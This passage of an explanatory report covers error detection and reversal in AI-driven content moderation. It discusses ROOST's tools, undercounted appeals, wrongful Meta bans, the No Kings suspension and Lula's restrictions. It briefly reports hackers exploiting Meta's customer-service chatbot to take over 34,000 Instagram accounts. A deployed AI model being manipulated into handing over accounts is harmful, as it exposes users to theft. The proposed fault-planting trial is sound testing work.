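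### What ROOST's tools offer

A team using Osprey and Coop would have to supply some of these controls itself. The table compares the plans ROOST published in May 2026 with its roadmap for the second half of the year.

| Feature | May 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode for rules in Osprey | Planned for 2026 | No mention |
| Batch processing of past events in Osprey | Planned for 2026 | No mention |
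| Golden sets and second reviews in Coop | Quality checks on reviewers planned for 2026, without these details | "Next" |
| Sampling of automated actions in Coop | No mention | "Next" |
| Backtesting in Coop | Evaluation datasets planned for 2027 | "Later" |
| Bulk actions from a data file in Coop | No mention | "Now" |

Golden sets are cases with agreed answers, which a team can use to measure reviewers or agents. In May, ROOST said that some operations teams it had spoken to audited decisions with nothing more systematic than spreadsheets. ROOST's planned features would improve on this, but it says that some advanced features marked "Next" depend on continued resources and a larger team.

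Shadow mode is missing from the later roadmap, with no reason given. ROOST may have finished, postponed or dropped it, so a team should check the current release of Osprey before relying on it. Osprey 1.1.0 addresses a different problem, load testing. Shen notes that people who wanted to benchmark a change previously had to build their own load generators, so their results couldn't be compared. Load tests measure whether the engine can keep up with traffic, but they don't detect whether it hides the wrong comments.

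Sampling is the easiest missing check to add. A team that logs every action can draw a random sample with a short database query and send it to reviewers as ordinary cases.

### Why appeals undercount errors

Appeals can find mistakes that audits didn't include, and users often know facts that the agent didn't have. But most mistakes may never lead to a successful appeal. If a tenth of the 360 people in the opening example appeal and the platform reverses half of those decisions, it will record 18 errors among 36,000 actions, an apparent error rate of 0.05% when the true rate is 1%.

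Some users don't appeal because they never notice the restriction, can't get into their account, or decide that one comment isn't worth the effort. Boston 25 News, a local broadcaster in Massachusetts, interviewed people locked out of Meta's platforms in early 2026 and found that some users start again with new profiles. The platform may then have no record that they disagreed with its decision.

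Automated appeals can hide errors too. If the same faulty system reviews its own decision and rejects the appeal, the platform may count the original decision as correct. Mistakes the system makes consistently will then improve its appeal figures, because fewer of its decisions are overturned.

A sudden change in appeals is more informative than their overall rate. If appeals from Portuguese speakers triple the day after a team edits a playbook, the team has good reason to investigate, even though it doesn't know how many affected users didn't appeal.

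Counts by outside groups have similar limits. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more wrongful takedowns, more people knowing where to report them, or both.

### Reversing many actions at once

Once a team finds a fault, it should look for the affected users rather than wait for them all to appeal. If each action record includes the versions of the playbook, model and rule involved, the team can search for all the actions the fault may have caused. It can then restore the content, notify the users and delete any penalties or account links that resulted.

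Reversing all of the agent's actions would be simple but often harmful. In the opening example, the agent took 36,000 actions in three days, of which 360 were wrong. If every action hid a comment, reversing them all would restore 35,640 violating comments. Having people recheck all 36,000 actions would take 2,400 hours. The team needs to narrow the search to cases with the feature that caused the mistake, or let a corrected and tested agent sort the cases first.

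The bulk actions that ROOST is adding to Coop could help reverse mistakes, though the roadmap doesn't mention reversals. Because Coop sends requests to the platform's own server, a lost request could leave a comment hidden after a moderator has tried to restore it. The roadmap lists tools for diagnosing failed deliveries under "Next".

Slow reversal can do more harm than slow detection. If the 360 wrongful actions happen at a steady rate over three days, the affected users lose 540 days of normal use before detection, an average of a day and a half each. If the platform then takes a week to reverse the actions, the users lose another 2,520 days.

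Some losses remain even after a platform restores a post or account. For example, a post about a weekend event may come back too late to reach its audience. The owner of a Massachusetts printing business told Boston 25 News that losing her accounts had cost her several thousand dollars compared with the previous year. She also lost her customers' reviews. A great-grandmother whose account Meta disabled over alleged child sexual exploitation called the accusation "more than devastating". Some people who heard such an accusation may never learn that it was false, even if the account is restored.

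### Wrongful account bans at Meta

Meta's automated enforcement failed on a large scale several times in 2026. These failures don't test ROOST's design, because no published account of them describes a chain of three agents with separate permissions.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into account bans. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta marked their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

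In another case, hackers took over the accounts of the organiser of JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and contacted Meta employees, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. Meta also restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright and restored it once more. A platform that reverses a ban should therefore also remove whatever caused it or flag the account for closer review, because otherwise the system may repeat its decision.

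Meta's spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that the company's newer systems make fewer mistakes than people. If he is right, these cases aren't evidence against the newer language models, but they still count against the appeals process, because users couldn't use it to get an obvious mistake corrected.

Making accounts easier to recover may also make them easier to steal, so a system that restores accounts needs strong identity checks. Constantin reports that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

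A restaurant owner whose account Meta had disabled told Boston 25 News that she followed the automated prompts and got it back within a few days. The printing business owner had been waiting for more than a year.

### The No Kings suspension

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. According to Wallace, organisers said the account went down at about 1.30pm Eastern time and was unavailable for about 90 minutes. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that the coalition didn't regain full access until 5.33pm.

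Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, its spokesman Andy Stone said the main cause was a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the usual rate, in bursts that resembled a bot. He didn't say who was operating the tool. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, according to The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*. That contradicts Meta's first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

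Stone attributed the suspension to Meta's "network security systems", so it wasn't an ordinary decision about whether a post broke the content rules, but the case is still useful for judging how mistakes are found and reversed. Meta said that an automated re-review found the mistake about an hour later, much faster than a human appeal often is. But the administrators didn't regain access when the page was restored, and the delay lasted for much of the day when they most needed that access.

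A random audit would be unlikely to catch a single mistaken suspension, and an hourly cap wouldn't prevent one, but a check before acting on accounts with a large audience might. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), the Oversight Board said that Meta should have included the No Kings accounts in its cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra review, and that this would probably have prevented the error. Such a programme protects prominent users, but a small business with 300 followers would still depend on the ordinary process.

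### Restrictions on Lula's accounts

Meta also restricted accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign against Flávio Bolsonaro. In September, it temporarily disabled Lula's campaign page. Meta blamed an "incorrect anti-fraud review", according to DT Next's *We need to talk about Meta* (2026), an opinion article by researchers who monitored the platforms during the election.

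More problems followed in October. Lula's campaign couldn't pay to promote Instagram posts for almost 24 hours on the 9th and 10th, Jovem Pan's *TSE fixa multa de R$ 7,5 milhões à Meta por descumprir ordens* reports. Meta blamed a worldwide fault in its advertising tool. His team also said some posts had no share button or played without sound, according to Mother Jones' *Big Tech will not broadcast your dissent* (2026).

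Meta gave separate explanations for two other complaints, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*. Meta said view counts on Instagram videos had frozen in more than 100 countries while distribution continued normally. It also said a loophole involving first names and candidates' numbers had let its AI tool create images of Bolsonaro for a day after it had blocked images of Lula. Meta denied political bias throughout.

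Brazil's electoral court intervened several times:

- On 10 October, it gave Meta 48 hours to list every measure it had applied to Lula's official accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta faces election interference accusations from Brazil's Lula da Silva*.
- On 15 October, it ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, with a possible fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, as Wallace reports.
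- On 19 October, it gave Meta 24 hours to prove compliance and doubled the possible daily fine, according to The Straits Times' *Meta has 24 hours to prove equal treatment of Lula, Bolsonaro*.

In its response on 20 October, Meta promised human review within two hours. The promise applied only to automatic restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts until the runoff on 25 October (Yeni Şafak, *Meta denies favoring Brazil candidates, adopts human ad review*). It would not have covered a frozen view count or a missing share button.

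Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the two-hour review worked. On 10 November, the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for failing to comply fully with its orders. TNOnline's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões de isonomia* reports that the judge found Meta had never said whether it imposed other automated restrictions during the period. Checking a promise of fast review requires a log of each restriction, when a person reviewed it and when the platform lifted it.

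The court didn't find enough evidence that Meta had deliberately favoured Bolsonaro. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens judiciais*, this type of case didn't allow a detailed technical investigation, and the judge called for better ways to audit platforms' algorithms.

Most of these faults weren't enforcement decisions, so an audit of enforcement actions would have missed them. A platform would need to monitor advertising tools and post features separately, and compare failure rates between candidates. That comparison could reveal unequal treatment even if every fault was accidental.

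### A trial of all three agents

No published test appears to cover ROOST's whole process, from an investigation through a reviewer's decision to automatic enforcement and reversal. Tests of the separate parts can't show how often a mistake passes through all of them or how long the team takes to undo it.

A useful trial would group similar cases by type of harm, language and account age, then randomly assign the cases in each group to three queues. In the first queue, reviewers would use their ordinary tools. In the second, they would also have the investigation and assistant agents. The third would add the production agent. Linked accounts should stay in the same queue, because evidence about one member of a spam ring affects decisions about the others. A platform that already enforces some rules automatically should include its existing system as another comparison.

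Each arrangement would get the same error budget, such as 5,000 points, and would have to stop automatic enforcement once it had used them. A wrongly hidden comment could count as one point for each day hidden, and a wrongly suspended account as 50 points for each day suspended. The team could then compare how many violations each arrangement handled correctly, and how many reviewer hours it used, for the same amount of harm to innocent users.

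People who haven't seen the agents' files should judge the results from the original evidence. They should also search a random sample of unflagged content for violations. Otherwise, an arrangement could stay within its budget by missing violations, and the trial wouldn't reveal the harm to victims.

The team could test containment directly by planting faults, such as putting a legitimate website on the list of fraudulent ones, linking unrelated accounts, hiding an important profile from the investigation agent or making a category in the harm taxonomy too broad. It should do this in a separate copy of the platform with test accounts, so that no real user is harmed. The staff should know that the trial includes planted faults, but not when or where.

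For each fault, the team would record how many wrongful actions followed, when someone noticed, when the actions stopped and when every affected account was back to normal. It would also check for leftover labels and account links that could cause the same mistake again. The team would still need evidence from the live queues about appeals and spammers' tactics, since test accounts don't behave like real users.

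With about 60 planted faults in each arrangement, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in the share of faults that reach users. The results should include the number of wrongful actions caused by the worst fault as well as the average per fault. If 59 faults cause no wrongful actions and one wrongly hides 6,000 comments, the average is 100 comments per fault, the same as if all 60 had hidden 100 each.
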